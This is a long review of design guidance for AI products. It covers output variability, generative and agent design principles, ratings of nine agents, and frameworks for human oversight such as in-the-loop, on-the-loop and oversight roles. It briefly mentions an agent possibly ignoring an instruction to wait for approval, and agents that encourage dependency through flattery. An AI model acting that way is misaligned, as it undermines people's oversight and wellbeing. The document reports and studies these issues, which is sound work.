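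The variation extends beyond wording to final answers and computer code. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) cites earlier studies that found this at temperature zero.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, although the company had made little effort to optimise the new software. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), some widely used software for running language models has begun to use this approach. *LLM-42* (2026) notes that batches of changing size are still a standard way to serve many users quickly, so a designer who buys access to a model shouldn't assume that temperature zero guarantees repeatable answers.

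Temperature zero also has a drawback for users, because text can become repetitive if the software always takes the highest-scoring token.

### Keeping and comparing results

If people may need a result again, the product should save the result as well as the request that produced it. For the same reason, a "regenerate" button should put the new version next to the old one. A request to change one paragraph shouldn't alter another that the user has already accepted, which in effect applies Guideline 14 to generated text. If a team may have to investigate a result later, the product should also record the model version and the material the model used.

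Some variation is harmless. The researchers interviewed by Reif and colleagues wanted consistent facts but varied stories, and didn't think consistent answers had to be identical. By that standard, two explanations of how to choose a password can use different words but shouldn't give conflicting advice. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) found that a model's security advice could be good but inconsistent across runs. Other people on a web forum can challenge a bad suggestion, but someone alone with a chatbot may become confused and take less care.

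Where variation is welcome, a product can show several results at once. *LLMartini* (2025) describes a prototype that sends a question to four chatbots and displays summaries of their answers side by side. This is manageable with four answers but not with a hundred. Some researchers in the interviews found long lists of outputs overwhelming. Another had asked her husband and a student to run requests hundreds of times by hand to find rare behaviours.

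Reif and colleagues built GROVE, a tool that merges many outputs into one diagram. Each output is a path through the diagram, and paths join where the wording is the same and split where it differs. In three studies with 47, 44 and 40 participants, the diagram worked better than a plain list for judging which of two sets of outputs was more varied, but the list worked better for finding specific differences. GROVE works best with short outputs that have a similar structure. It seems more useful to a developer testing a product than to someone who needs one thank-you letter.

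### Do several answers help people spot mistakes?

People who see conflicting answers could realize that at least one is wrong. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested this in *One vs. Many* by having 252 people read one, two or three AI-generated passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Each passage gave either the right answer, the United Kingdom, or the wrong one, Germany. Participants then answered three questions about the subject.

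People who saw conflicting passages thought the AI was less capable, but on average they scored about the same on the questions as people whose passages agreed. They did better only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as how many of the passages were correct. Even then, the advantage was clear with two passages but not with three, where participants seemed to follow whatever most of the passages said.

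The experiment also recorded whether people gave up their own initial answer for the one in most of the passages. Among those who read three passages, the results were:

| | Gave up a wrong answer for a right one | Gave up a right answer for a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| All three passages agreed | 11 of 12 | 8 of 9 |
| Two passages against one | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

Disagreement made people less willing to follow the AI, by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong. The groups are small, and the table shows little evidence that disagreement helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

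Contradictions within a single answer had a larger effect in an experiment with 308 people. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave participants difficult questions, along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. When Theta gave a wrong answer with a consistent explanation, people agreed with it 83.3% of the time. When the explanation contradicted itself, agreement fell to 69.7%, and the share of correct final answers rose from 16.7% to 30.3%. One such explanation gave population figures that didn't support Theta's claim about Brazil's share of South America's population.

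Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, so those three questions may just have been easier to get right. None of the right answers had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also make people less likely to accept right answers. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), another study with an AI called Theta, found that consistency affected secondary measures of reliance but not how often participants were right.

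Showing several answers can also mislead people when the answers agree, because a model that has learned something false may repeat it in every sample. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, 57 people started with a different answer from the AI's and then saw either a single passage or several that agreed. Of these, 54 switched, 18 of them to the wrong answer. A product that shows three matching answers should therefore not present them as independent confirmation.

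### Uncertainty as a design material

Most of this advice treats a model's unpredictability as a problem to reduce or explain. In *Machine Learning Uncertainty as a Design Material*, Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2021) argue that designers can also work with it, much as they do with the properties of other materials. They use "uncertainty" to mean noise in the data and doubt about how well a model fits the world. This differs from indeterminism, but their argument also applies to products whose outputs vary.

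They draw on post-phenomenology, a branch of philosophy that studies how technologies shape what people perceive and do. An ultrasound scanner, for example, leads people to see a fetus as a patient. From four design projects, the researchers derive three concepts:

- Thingly uncertainty is the capacity of a device to be uncertain about its surroundings and so to relate to them in varying ways. A lamp that can't tell whether anyone is in the room might dim instead of switching off.
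- Pattern leakage occurs when patterns from a model enter the world that the model is supposed to represent. The name "Elara Voss" seems to be a case of this. Reif and colleagues report that it did not appear in public records or published text before 2023, but language models now use it so often for fictional characters that people treat it as a sign of AI writing.
- Futures creep is the way predictions change how people experience the present, as when climate forecasts affect how someone sees today's weather.

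These ideas are useful when a team is deciding what to make. They suggest products the team would miss if it thought only about removing errors, such as a writing tool that offers several directions for a story. But random sampling doesn't guarantee much variety, as the popularity of "Elara Voss" shows.

Benjamin and colleagues accept that engineers have good reasons to minimise uncertainty in many products, but designers can't tell from their three concepts which products those are. It matters a great deal whether the person affected can choose among the results. A novelist can generate ten opening lines and throw away nine. A loan applicant gets one decision, and has good reason to complain if the bank's system rejects an application it might have approved an hour later.

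## How does the guidance change for systems that generate content or carry out tasks?

The 2019 guidelines suit features that make one small contribution at a time, such as a recommender or a phone keyboard. The user sees the output at once and can ignore it, and usually nothing happens until they accept it. An email filter acts without asking, but the user can move a misfiled message back. Zhu, Wang and colleagues argue in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) that guidance from that period was mainly for bounded tasks like search and recommendations. Assistants now write whole documents, and agents pursue a goal over many steps, using other software.

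### Products that generate content

Someone using an image or text generator describes the result they want and leaves the method to the model. *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, He and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes some of the earlier advice hard to apply. Microsoft's Guideline 1 is to make clear what a system can do, but large models have abilities their developers didn't anticipate, and users discover much of what works by trial and error. Guideline 11, on explaining why the system did something, may matter less to a person who only wants a good picture.

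The IBM team also considers much of Google's advice too specific to models that sort things into classes. It thinks false positives and false negatives have no meaning for generated content. That goes too far, because a meeting summary can report a decision that nobody made (a false positive) or leave out one that was made (a false negative).

IBM's alternative has six principles, each with four strategies. The first three in the table reinterpret familiar problems, and the other three address problems the team considers specific to generative AI.

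| Principle | Strategies |
|---|---|
| Design responsibly | Start from users' needs; resolve conflicts between the values of the people involved; decide whether to expose or restrict unplanned abilities; test and monitor for harm |
| Design for mental models | Tell users that results vary; teach them to use the system well; find out how they think it works; let it learn about them |
| Design for appropriate trust and reliance | Explain what the system does well and badly; show the sources behind an output; slow users down at key decisions; make the AI's role clear |
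| Design for generative variability | Produce several outputs; show users what they have already made and where they could go next; let them sort and label outputs; point out differences |
| Design for co-creation | Help users write requests; offer general settings, such as the number of outputs; offer settings for the particular task; let both user and AI edit the result |
| Design for imperfection | Warn that outputs may not match expectations; measure them by the standards of the field; offer ways to improve them; collect feedback |

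Under the last principle, an output is imperfect if it contains a flaw, such as a bug in a program, or if it has no flaws but isn't what the user had in mind. Weisz and colleagues note that better models might eliminate the flaws but not the mismatches, since a short request rarely contains everything a person wants. Tools for refining a result would therefore be useful even if a model made no errors.

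How a designer applies the principles depends on the user's goal. Someone repairing a program wants one version that works, so generating several is useful mainly if the product can test them and show the best one. Someone looking for a company name may want to see every suggestion.

The team began with a literature review, which produced seven principles and 22 strategies. It then collected comments from a workshop of about 50 researchers and from colleagues at IBM, where more than 1,000 design practitioners had viewed the draft. Next, 18 practitioners looked for examples of the principles in nine products, including ChatGPT, Midjourney and GitHub Copilot, with two people examining each product. They first listed examples without seeing the strategies, to help them notice features the list had missed. Microsoft's 2019 study had no such step. Finally, two IBM product teams used the principles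 in their own design work. All the evaluators worked at IBM, and eight of the 18 had little experience of designing generative products.

### Apple's advice on generative features

Apple added a page on generative AI to its design guidance in June 2025. Apple's *What's new* (2026), a log of changes to that guidance, records a revision a year later. The new advice covers letting people refine results and giving them feedback while the app generates content. Neither matters much for a keyboard suggestion, because it appears instantly and the user can type over it.

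A generative feature can also refuse a request. Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a conference session for developers, bases the app's response on who started the task. If the safety filter blocks a suggestion that nobody requested, the app doesn't have to show a message. If someone is waiting for a result, the app should explain that it can't process the request and perhaps offer alternatives. Image Playground, for example, lets people undo the wording that triggered the filter.

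The session also warns developers not to treat the small language model built into Apple's devices as a source of facts. Asked for popular bagel flavours, the model described a plain bagel as covered in toppings. This error might be funny in a bakery game but would mislead people in a reference app. Developers also have to consider how people will use an output. Someone may cook from a generated recipe that contains nuts, so the app could show an allergy warning or let people enter their dietary restrictions.

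### When an agent has already taken twenty steps

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to move a workshop to Thursday. The agent takes twenty steps, which include checking calendars, cancelling one room, booking another, changing the catering order and emailing the participants. The manager then notices that the agent chose the wrong Thursday at step three. Such mistakes become more likely as tasks get longer, even if each step is reliable. If every step has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, all twenty will be right only about 67% of the time.

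Correction (Guideline 9) is much harder here than with a badly cropped photo, because seventeen later steps depend on the mistake. The agent can change the calendar entries back, but someone else may have taken the old room, and the participants have read the email. Undoing only the last step is of little use, so the manager needs a record of every step, a way to return to step three, and a list of the effects that the agent can't reverse.

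The mistake is easier to catch before the agent acts on it, and software developers have found ways to do this with coding agents. *What Should I Do?* (Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2026) turned comments from 860 Microsoft developers into 35 guidelines for using AI in software engineering. Several apply equally well to the workshop agent, which should show its plan first, deliver work in pieces that a person can review, and hold consequential changes until someone approves them. One developer wanted approvals "enforced by actual governance tools", since an agent might ignore an instruction to wait. Norman had asked for such approvals in 1994.

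The guideline on dismissal (Guideline 8) also needs rewriting. Ignoring a suggested word leaves the text unchanged, but closing an agent's window might leave the agent running, or stop it after it has cancelled one room but before it has booked another. The designer has to decide whether a stop button pauses the agent at once, lets it finish the current step or reverses what it has done, and the button should make that clear.

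Explanation (Guideline 11) matters more for this agent than for an image generator. A label such as "Because you've read mysteries" explains one recommendation, but twenty such labels would make it hard for the manager to find the one they need, which shows that the agent took "Thursday" to mean next week. A short list of the agent's assumptions, with the full record also available, would probably be more useful.

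Other rules carry over with little change. People still need to know what a system can do and how often it fails, and they want it to choose a good moment to interrupt. Asking when in doubt (Guideline 10) becomes more important, though an agent that asked at every step would save the manager little work. One developer suggested that requests for clarification should be "risk-based". Horvitz's rule for acting or asking leads to the same conclusion, because the loss from a wrong choice includes all the work built on it. The agent should therefore be more willing to ask about early choices that later steps depend on.

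### Fourteen principles for agents

In June 2026, Zhu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a set of principles for agents that keeps the four stages of Microsoft's list.

| Stage | Principle | What the designer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Initially | 1. Set accurate expectations | Explain the agent's purpose, abilities and limits before first use |
| Initially | 2. Calibrate anthropomorphism to task and context | Make the agent only as human-like as the task requires |
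| Initially | 3. Establish clear relational framing | Make clear whether it is, say, an assistant or a companion, and give users time to learn before it acts |
| During interaction | 4. Negotiate shared control | Let control shift with the task and its risks, and let users override the agent at any point |
| During interaction | 5. Make intent transparent | Show the agent's reasoning and intentions in as much detail as the task and user require |
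| During interaction | 6. Use appropriate social cues | Use warmth and signs of shared identity without encouraging too much trust or stereotypes |
| During interaction | 7. Manage proactive initiative | Respond by default, and keep interruptions that aren't urgent to a minimum |
| Over time | 8. Adapt to user state dynamically | Go by what users currently do, not just by what they said at the start |
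| Over time | 9. Capture user goals and values in memory | Store what users want and care about as well as what they did |
| Over time | 10. Actively prevent unhealthy dependency | Remove features that needlessly make users dependent |
| Over time | 11. Maintain behavioral consistency | Prefer predictable errors to random ones |
| When things go wrong | 12. Support shared repair | Divide the work of resolving misunderstandings between agent and user |
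| When things go wrong | 13. Tailor recovery to failure type | Concentrate on preventing the most costly errors |
| When things go wrong | 14. Combine cognitive and affective repair | Explain what went wrong and acknowledge the mistake |

To derive them, the team searched the ACM Digital Library, a large computing archive, for papers published since 2019 with "human-agent", or both "agent" and "design", in the title. The search returned 216 records, and 106 remained after the team removed papers that involved no people, offered no evidence or were otherwise unsuitable. They coded these papers by topics such as the type of agent and the outcomes measured, then grouped the results into 15 candidate principles. After trying the principles out on existing agents, they dropped one that concerned the design process rather than the agent's behaviour.

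The team's search terms affected which papers it found. Many concern virtual characters, robots or programs that negotiate, while a study of a coding "assistant" would have matched only if its title also contained one of the search terms. This may be why none of the 14 principles tells designers to make an agent's actions reversible. Principle 12 lets users correct an agent's interpretation, but that correction would still leave the workshop's participants with the wrong date.

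The evidence also varies by principle. Principle 12 rests mainly on a single study, in which people preferred to share the work of resolving misunderstandings with the agent and least liked adapting to the agent. Principle 11 draws on experiments with a collaborative game, in which players could compensate for an agent's errors if the errors followed a pattern. Zhu and colleagues conclude that designers should put consistency before accuracy. This is reasonable where users see the errors and can learn the pattern, but consistent errors don't help a loan applicant who is wrongly refused.

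Some of the research behind Principle 13 measures loss of trust, which can differ from harm to the user. People lose less trust in an agent that fails to act than in one that acts wrongly. Yet an agent that fails to pay an electricity bill may do more harm than one that pays it twice.

### Nine agents inspected

The team then had three evaluators inspect nine agents, spending about an hour and a half on each. They used each agent first as a newcomer and then as a returning user, and looked for examples of the agent following or violating each principle. They rated it from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed), leaving out principles that didn't apply. These are the averages for the three agents that scored highest and the four that scored lowest:

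| Agent | Purpose | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | General assistant | +1.14 |
| Claude Chat | General assistant | +0.64 |
| Claude Code | Programming | +0.43 |
| Ash | Mental health support | −0.20 |
| Pine AI | Personal finance | −0.25 |
| Consensus | Academic search | −0.31 |
| Character.ai | Companionship and role play | −0.36 |

The other two were Manus, which carries out general tasks with limited supervision, and Claude Design, which produces visual designs.

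The agents followed the principles for managing an interaction most consistently and those for behaviour over time least. Scores averaged −1.22 for Principle 10, on dependency, and −0.50 for Principle 9, on remembering goals and values. The agents did fairly well on the early principles except Principle 3, on their relationship to the user, where they scored −0.67.

Each published rating comes from one evaluator, so these figures depend heavily on individual judgement. ChatGPT's average covers 14 ratings, so changing one rating by a point would move the average by 0.07. The gap between ChatGPT and Character.ai is far too large for such a change to explain, but the order of the bottom four means little.

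Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents in emotionally sensitive or high-stakes settings follow the principles least. Their grouping is debatable because it puts a search engine for research papers together with a mental health service. The three highest-scoring agents also come from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI companies, so the difference may be due as much to the companies' resources as to the setting.

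The low score for Principle 10 matters because the possible harm is serious. The researchers mention news reports of a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. In ninety minutes, an evaluator can observe features that might encourage dependency, such as flattery, exaggerated claims about the agent's abilities or unclear boundaries, but not dependency itself. The research cited for this principle is largely proposals and people's own worries about relying on agents too much, so it doesn't establish how much any one feature contributes to dependency.

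Failures were also hard to observe. The evaluators could apply Principle 13 to only four of the nine agents, partly because they would have had to provoke errors. Microsoft's evaluators had similar trouble in 2019 with unclear goals and updates. An agent's response to failure matters a lot to its users, so a team probably needs to cause failures deliberately, such as by giving the agent a booking site that stops working at step twelve.

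The researchers accept that the principles are too general to replace measurements. They suggest turning each principle into something a team can test. For shared control, the team might check whether a user can inspect, interrupt, override and redirect the agent.

### How long does such guidance last?

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that many of the agents in their sources followed scripts or fixed rules. They still expect the principles to last, because the principles describe a relationship between a person and an agent and don't depend on the technology. Apple's record only partly fits this expectation. The June 2026 revision changed the advice on choosing a type of model, which one would expect to age quickly, but it also added advice on refining results, which people had needed to do from the start. On the same day, Apple made only minor changes to its older page on machine learning.

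Choudhuri and colleagues tested more directly whether their guidelines would last. They wrote them from a 2025 survey, then deliberately waited a year, while AI tools changed rapidly, before asking other developers about them. In August and September 2026, 217 developers at Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub and 41 at the drug company Pfizer rated the guidelines for the kinds of work they did. When developers gave a definite answer, they found a guideline clear 92% of the time, found it relevant to their work 91% of the time and wanted to adopt it 89% of the time.

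Support was strongest for some of the most general guidelines. Asking for clarification instead of guessing was relevant to 99% of participants, and 98% wanted to adopt it. Only 62% wanted to adopt the guideline on automating routine communication, and 61% the one on limiting AI's role in mentoring. While 95% considered labelling AI's contributions relevant, only 81% wanted to do it. One developer feared that labelling would encourage the excuse "not my fault, AI wrote that!"

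The results show that the guidelines still made sense to developers after a year, but not whether support had changed, because nobody rated the guidelines in 2025. Only 8.3% of the Microsoft developers invited to the second survey responded, and developers who want to adopt a rule may not follow it under a deadline. General wording also helps a rule keep developers' support, since few developers would ever say that an AI should guess instead of asking, however capable the tools were.

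The five guidelines that forbid AI to do something, such as change live systems on its own or certify its own work, may be the first to become outdated. Between 83% and 86% of developers wanted to adopt each of them, compared with more than 90% for most of the guidelines on using AI in the same kinds of work. One developer already wanted agents to have access to live systems, provided that a person stayed in control. These prohibitions depend on how far people trust current tools, so a team that adopts them should also decide when to review them.

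More specialised guidance also keeps appearing. Reddig, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines for Designing AI Technologies to Support Adult Learning*, drew 19 guidelines from experience with seven teaching tools. Lists like this may provide the field-specific examples that designers found lacking in Google's guidebook, but those examples will probably become outdated sooner than a general rule.

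## What roles can a person have in a decision made with a model?

Keeping a person in control of an agent could mean having them approve every change, giving them ten minutes to cancel one, or sending them a log of changes afterward. Researchers have proposed several sets of names for these archetypes, which are recurring ways to divide work between a person and a model. The sets overlap, and the same word has different meanings in some of them.

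An invented case of a woman applying for housing benefit makes the roles easier to compare. The benefits office's system collects her payroll and rent records, estimates her monthly income and recommends refusing her claim. The recommendation is wrong because the model counted a one-off payment of overdue wages as regular income. Anyone who looked at her payslips would notice the error.

### Levels of automation

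The oldest set comes from engineering. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, turned it into a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. In short, the levels are:

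1. The computer gives no help.
2. It lists all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts and informs the person only if its own rules call for it.
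10. It acts entirely without the person.

Parasuraman and colleagues also divide a task into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and each stage can have its own level. They rate a cockpit "pull up!" alarm at level 4 for choosing an action, because it suggests one but the pilots still fly the plane. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) describes a system for executive coaches that is at level 10 for acquiring and analysing information and level 1 for the other two stages. The system picks out cues during a session, and the coach works out what they mean and what to ask next.

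The benefits system also acquires and analyses information by itself, then suggests a decision. An officer makes the final choice and sends the letter. The mistake happened earlier, in the analysis, even though an officer decides every claim. If the officer's screen shows only the estimated income and not the payslips, the officer will make a free choice based on a wrong figure. Giving the whole system a single level would hide the fact that the analysis is automated and the final choice is not.

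### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on policy usually use a shorter list, parts of which have a long history in the debate about autonomous weapons. Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, describe four arrangements: human in command, in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. The EU's ethics guidelines for AI name all but the last as ways to ensure oversight, according to era.gv.at's *AI Ethics Guidelines*. For the housing claim, they might work like this:

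| Arrangement | Who sees what | When | With what power |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | An officer sees the recommendation and perhaps the payslips | Before the decision takes effect | Accepts or changes it, and nothing happens until then |
| On the loop | An officer sees a list of decisions and can open any of them | While the system runs, or afterwards | Can stop, change or reverse a decision |
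| Out of the loop | Nobody in the office sees the claim | Never | None |
| In command | Managers see totals, complaints and audits, but not this claim | Before launch and at reviews | Decide whether and how the office uses the system |

The officer in the loop will at least open this claim. The officer on the loop may have hundreds of decisions on the list and no reason to choose this one. Managers in command might spot an unusual number of refusals and suspend the system, but they wouldn't know about this claimant unless she complained. She doesn't see the income estimate in any of these arrangements unless the office decides to show it to her.

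These terms are less precise than they look. Kowald and colleagues define both "in the loop" and "on the loop" as letting people intervene. Their examples distinguish the two more clearly. A physician who reviews suggested diagnoses and decides on the treatment is in the loop, and an operator who watches an autonomous vehicle remotely and steps in only in emergencies is on the loop. But a manager who may override hiring recommendations and rarely looks at them could fit either definition. Computer scientists also use "in the loop" for people who label examples during a model's training and take no part in later decisions.

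### A gate or a switch

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) instead defines the terms by the person's causal role. A person in the loop is "constitutive", meaning the process can't produce an effective decision without them. A person on the loop is "corrective", meaning the process produces decisions by default, but the person can prevent, change or override them from outside. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

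The two roles differ in what happens if the person does nothing. Suppose the officer is ill on a day when the system processes 200 claims. If the officer has to approve each decision, 200 people wait, but if the officer has until the evening to veto decisions, all 200 take effect, including the mistaken refusal. These roles are only one level apart on the ten-level scale, at levels 5 and 6, but Baum and Laux argue that they differ in kind. Requiring approval isn't always safer, since a claimant who waits too long for it may also lose her home.

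The same person can be in the loop for one decision and on the loop for another. In an example from Baum and Laux, a car asks its driver to confirm lane changes but chooses its own route unless the driver objects. Its emergency braking is too fast for anyone to correct, so the driver can influence it only by adjusting its settings beforehand. Similarly, a benefits office could require a person to approve refusals but send awards automatically. Calling a whole system "human in the loop" therefore describes it incompletely.

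The timing of a correction also matters. Baum and Laux distinguish three kinds of on-the-loop arrangement:

- Synchronous: the officer can step in before a decision takes effect, even if that means checking the day's decisions in one batch.
- Asynchronous: the officer reviews past decisions and changes how the system will handle later ones.
- Anticipatory: the officer sets limits in advance, such as a rule that the system may not refuse a claim on income alone, and revises them after seeing how they work.

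An asynchronous review that found the mistake about overdue wages would protect future applicants, but this woman would already have been refused. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed a real case of asynchronous review for three months. Eight tutors on a university statistics course reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and the course's 159 students. The students had already read the answers, so the tutors' feedback could improve only later ones. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback first and used it to update the assistant only once. The tutors remained unsure whether their corrections made any difference.

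### Why approving every case may not be oversight

Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor a system and intervene so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. They place this person "on the loop". By contrast, an officer who has to approve every claim is part of the process that produces the decisions. If the officer clicks "approve" each time without thinking, the process still requires a person's approval, but nobody is overseeing it.

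The argument is convincing for careless approval but weaker for careful approval. An officer who reads the payslips and rejects the mistaken refusal has done an overseer's job, and seems to meet the definition as worded. Baum and Laux exclude this officer only because they assume from the start that oversight is external to the process. They accept that one person can hold both roles, but then the officer is checking a process that includes the officer's own work. Someone outside the process could notice that the officer had approved all 400 recommendations, at six seconds each. Baum and Laux suggest adding such a person where the front-line officer has to do both jobs, and designing the system to flag where the officer's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

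The distinction has legal consequences in the EU. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", and many readers take it to require a person in the loop. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-run on-the-loop arrangement may protect people better than an approval step that is only a formality.

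An overseer also needs some ability to judge cases independently of the model. Baum and Laux call a person and a model "complementary" if the person could reach the same judgement by other means, as a judge can weigh a risk score against the facts of the case. They call the combination "hybrid" if the person's judgement depends on the way the model represents the case. One of their examples is an intensive-care clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger has come to follow the system's alerts. A benefits officer who has read a model's income estimates for years might likewise look for the same signs as the model and miss the same exceptions, even with full power to overrule it.

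### How much can the person's answer change?

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify arrangements by how much a person's input can affect the result. They use the oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. It is a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. In their account, the person is that source.

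They call a question real if different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs. A form that asks for the officer's opinion and then ignores it doesn't contain a real question. The power to stop the program doesn't count as an answer either. This gives three classes:

| Class | Real questions | In the housing claim | Likely failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None, but the person can stop the program | The officer lets the refusal go ahead or stops it | Fatigue, too much faith in the system, lack of courage or authority to stop it |
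| Endpoint action | One, at the end, and the answer is the output | The officer chooses the final award from several | Unclear or incomplete information, too little time, a biased judgement that nobody checks |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no fixed limit | The system asks about the wages, recalculates, then asks about the rent | Unclear roles, fatigue, biases that add up, many exchanges that change little |

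Under trivial monitoring, the system computes a function that doesn't depend on the person. Endpoint action corresponds to a "many-one reduction", in which the program turns the whole problem into one question and returns the answer unchanged. Involved interaction corresponds to a "Turing reduction", in which the program can use each answer to decide what to ask next.

The mathematics doesn't account for how hard a question is for a person to answer. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a fixed series of 20 yes-or-no questions could in principle become a single choice from a list of 2<sup>20</sup> options. An officer who can answer 20 questions still couldn't read a list of 1,048,576 possible awards.

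The failures in the table are tendencies, not measured rates. Chiodo and colleagues derived their categories of failure from earlier research and from ethics consultations with start-ups between 2020 and 2022. They illustrate trivial monitoring with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The operator could brake or steer, but had had nothing to do for 19 minutes and was looking down. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying them, and warned the operator only 0.2 seconds before impact. A person takes about that long to react, so the warning came too late to help, though an attentive operator might still have seen the pedestrian. Chiodo and colleagues object that the operator bore the legal liability and the company did not.

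They favour involved interaction where possible, because people can learn something about what the system is doing from each real question it asks. If the benefits system asked "Is the payment in March regular income?", the officer would probably catch the mistake. This only works if the system asks about the right thing, and a model with high confidence in a wrong answer about the wages may ask only about the rent.

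Chiodo and colleagues also consider one trade-off unavoidable. Putting more questions to the person makes the process easier to explain but makes responsibility harder to assign, because the result depends on a long chain of human and machine steps. This trade-off may be avoidable in a benefits system that gives repeatable results and records the officer's answers, because an investigator can rerun the claim with one answer changed and see whether the decision changes.

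The formal account also conflicts with the causal one. Suppose the officer has to sign every decision but can only approve or stop it. For Baum and Laux, this officer is in the loop because nothing takes effect without the signature. Chiodo and colleagues classify the same role as trivial monitoring, which they equate with a limited form of being on the loop. A supervisor who can rewrite any award but doesn't have to act is on the loop for Baum and Laux, yet has more influence on the result than the officer. A designer therefore has to specify both whether a decision requires the person's action and how much the person can change the result.

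Stopping the program can also be a poor remedy. If a person stops it from wrongly refusing a claim, the claimant is better off than if the refusal had gone through, but still receives no money until someone else decides the claim.

### When only some cases reach a person

The accounts so far describe what happens to one decision. An office can also treat claims differently, and Crowston and Bolici (2019), in *Impacts of Machine Learning on Work*, have a name for that. From 131 press articles in English, Italian and Russian, they derived three patterns:

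- Decision support: the system suggests one or a few responses, and a person chooses. Google's Smart Reply, which offers three answers to an email, is an example.
- Blended decision making: the system decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. Alternatively, a person picks out the cases it should handle.
- Complete automation: the system handles every case, while people monitor it and adjust its settings.

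Blended decision making relies on deferral, in which the model passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. Suppose the benefits system decides 800 of 1,000 claims and defers 200. If 2% of its decisions are wrong, 16 claimants get a wrong decision that no officer has seen. The refusal over the overdue wages will be one of them if the model's confidence score was high. Even careful officers can't catch these errors, because the system sends them only the claims with low confidence scores.

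Crowston and Bolici describe a Moscow court's plan to have a system prepare decisions in "indisputable" cases, where judges would step in only after a complaint. They doubt that relying on complaints is enough. They also ask how anyone would learn a profession if the system took over the simple cases that beginners start with. A benefits office that automated its 800 easiest claims might have trouble finding officers who could judge the other 200.

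A person's role in practice can also differ from their official role. A doctor may have the authority to reject a system's advice but fear a malpractice suit if they do. Crowston and Bolici describe this as nominal decision support that is in effect complete automation. Their patterns come from a pilot analysis of press reports, which rarely describe the effects on workers in detail, so the patterns show which arrangements exist but not how common each one is.

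They match their patterns to a ten-level scale by Pacaux and colleagues. At levels 7 to 9 of this scale, the system requests a person's input before it goes ahead, whereas at the same levels of the older scale that Parasuraman and colleagues used, it acts without requesting input. "Level 7" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer names the scale.

### Roles for people who use agents

An agent takes many steps, so its user may need a role that covers the whole task. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five, from the least autonomous agent to the most:

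| User's role | What the user does | What the user can control |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans the work and asks the agent for help | The whole task, since the agent acts only on request or with approval |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Can edit the agent's plan and output, and take over at any time |
| Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | Can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to edit its work or take over |
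| Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck, or needs a password or permission | Can specify in advance which actions need approval |
| Observer | Reads a log of what the agent does | Has only an emergency off-switch |

An officer operating an agent to process the housing claim would probably open the payslips and see the unusual payment. As a consultant, the officer would find out about the payment if the agent asked how to calculate the income. As an approver, the officer would see the refusal only if refusals required permission, and might then see the decision without the calculation behind it. As an observer, the officer could find the mistake in the log, but could only respond by switching off the agent.

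Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from an agent's capability. A designer can have a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a weak one work alone on a simple task. This usefully corrects the assumption that a better model should automatically get more freedom. Their proposed test of autonomy fits the argument less well, because it measures the least help an agent needs to reach a given success rate. A benefits office, for example, may want an officer involved in refusals even if the agent could handle them alone.

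The *TrustX* framework adopts these five roles to classify the risks of agents and calls for stricter controls at the more autonomous levels. The role names can be confused with those on an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also lists. That scale names the AI's role instead of the user's, so its "consultant" is an AI that acts only when a person calls on it. Among the five user roles, a "consultant" is a person who advises an agent that leads the work.

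### Is there a loop at all?

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would drop the loop metaphor for most decision systems. The metaphor fits a remotely controlled robot, where sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions to motors, and the sensors register the result. An operator who watches and steers the robot is in that loop. A benefits system, by contrast, collects records from an employer and a landlord and sends the claimant a letter, but nothing routinely flows back to the employer or landlord.

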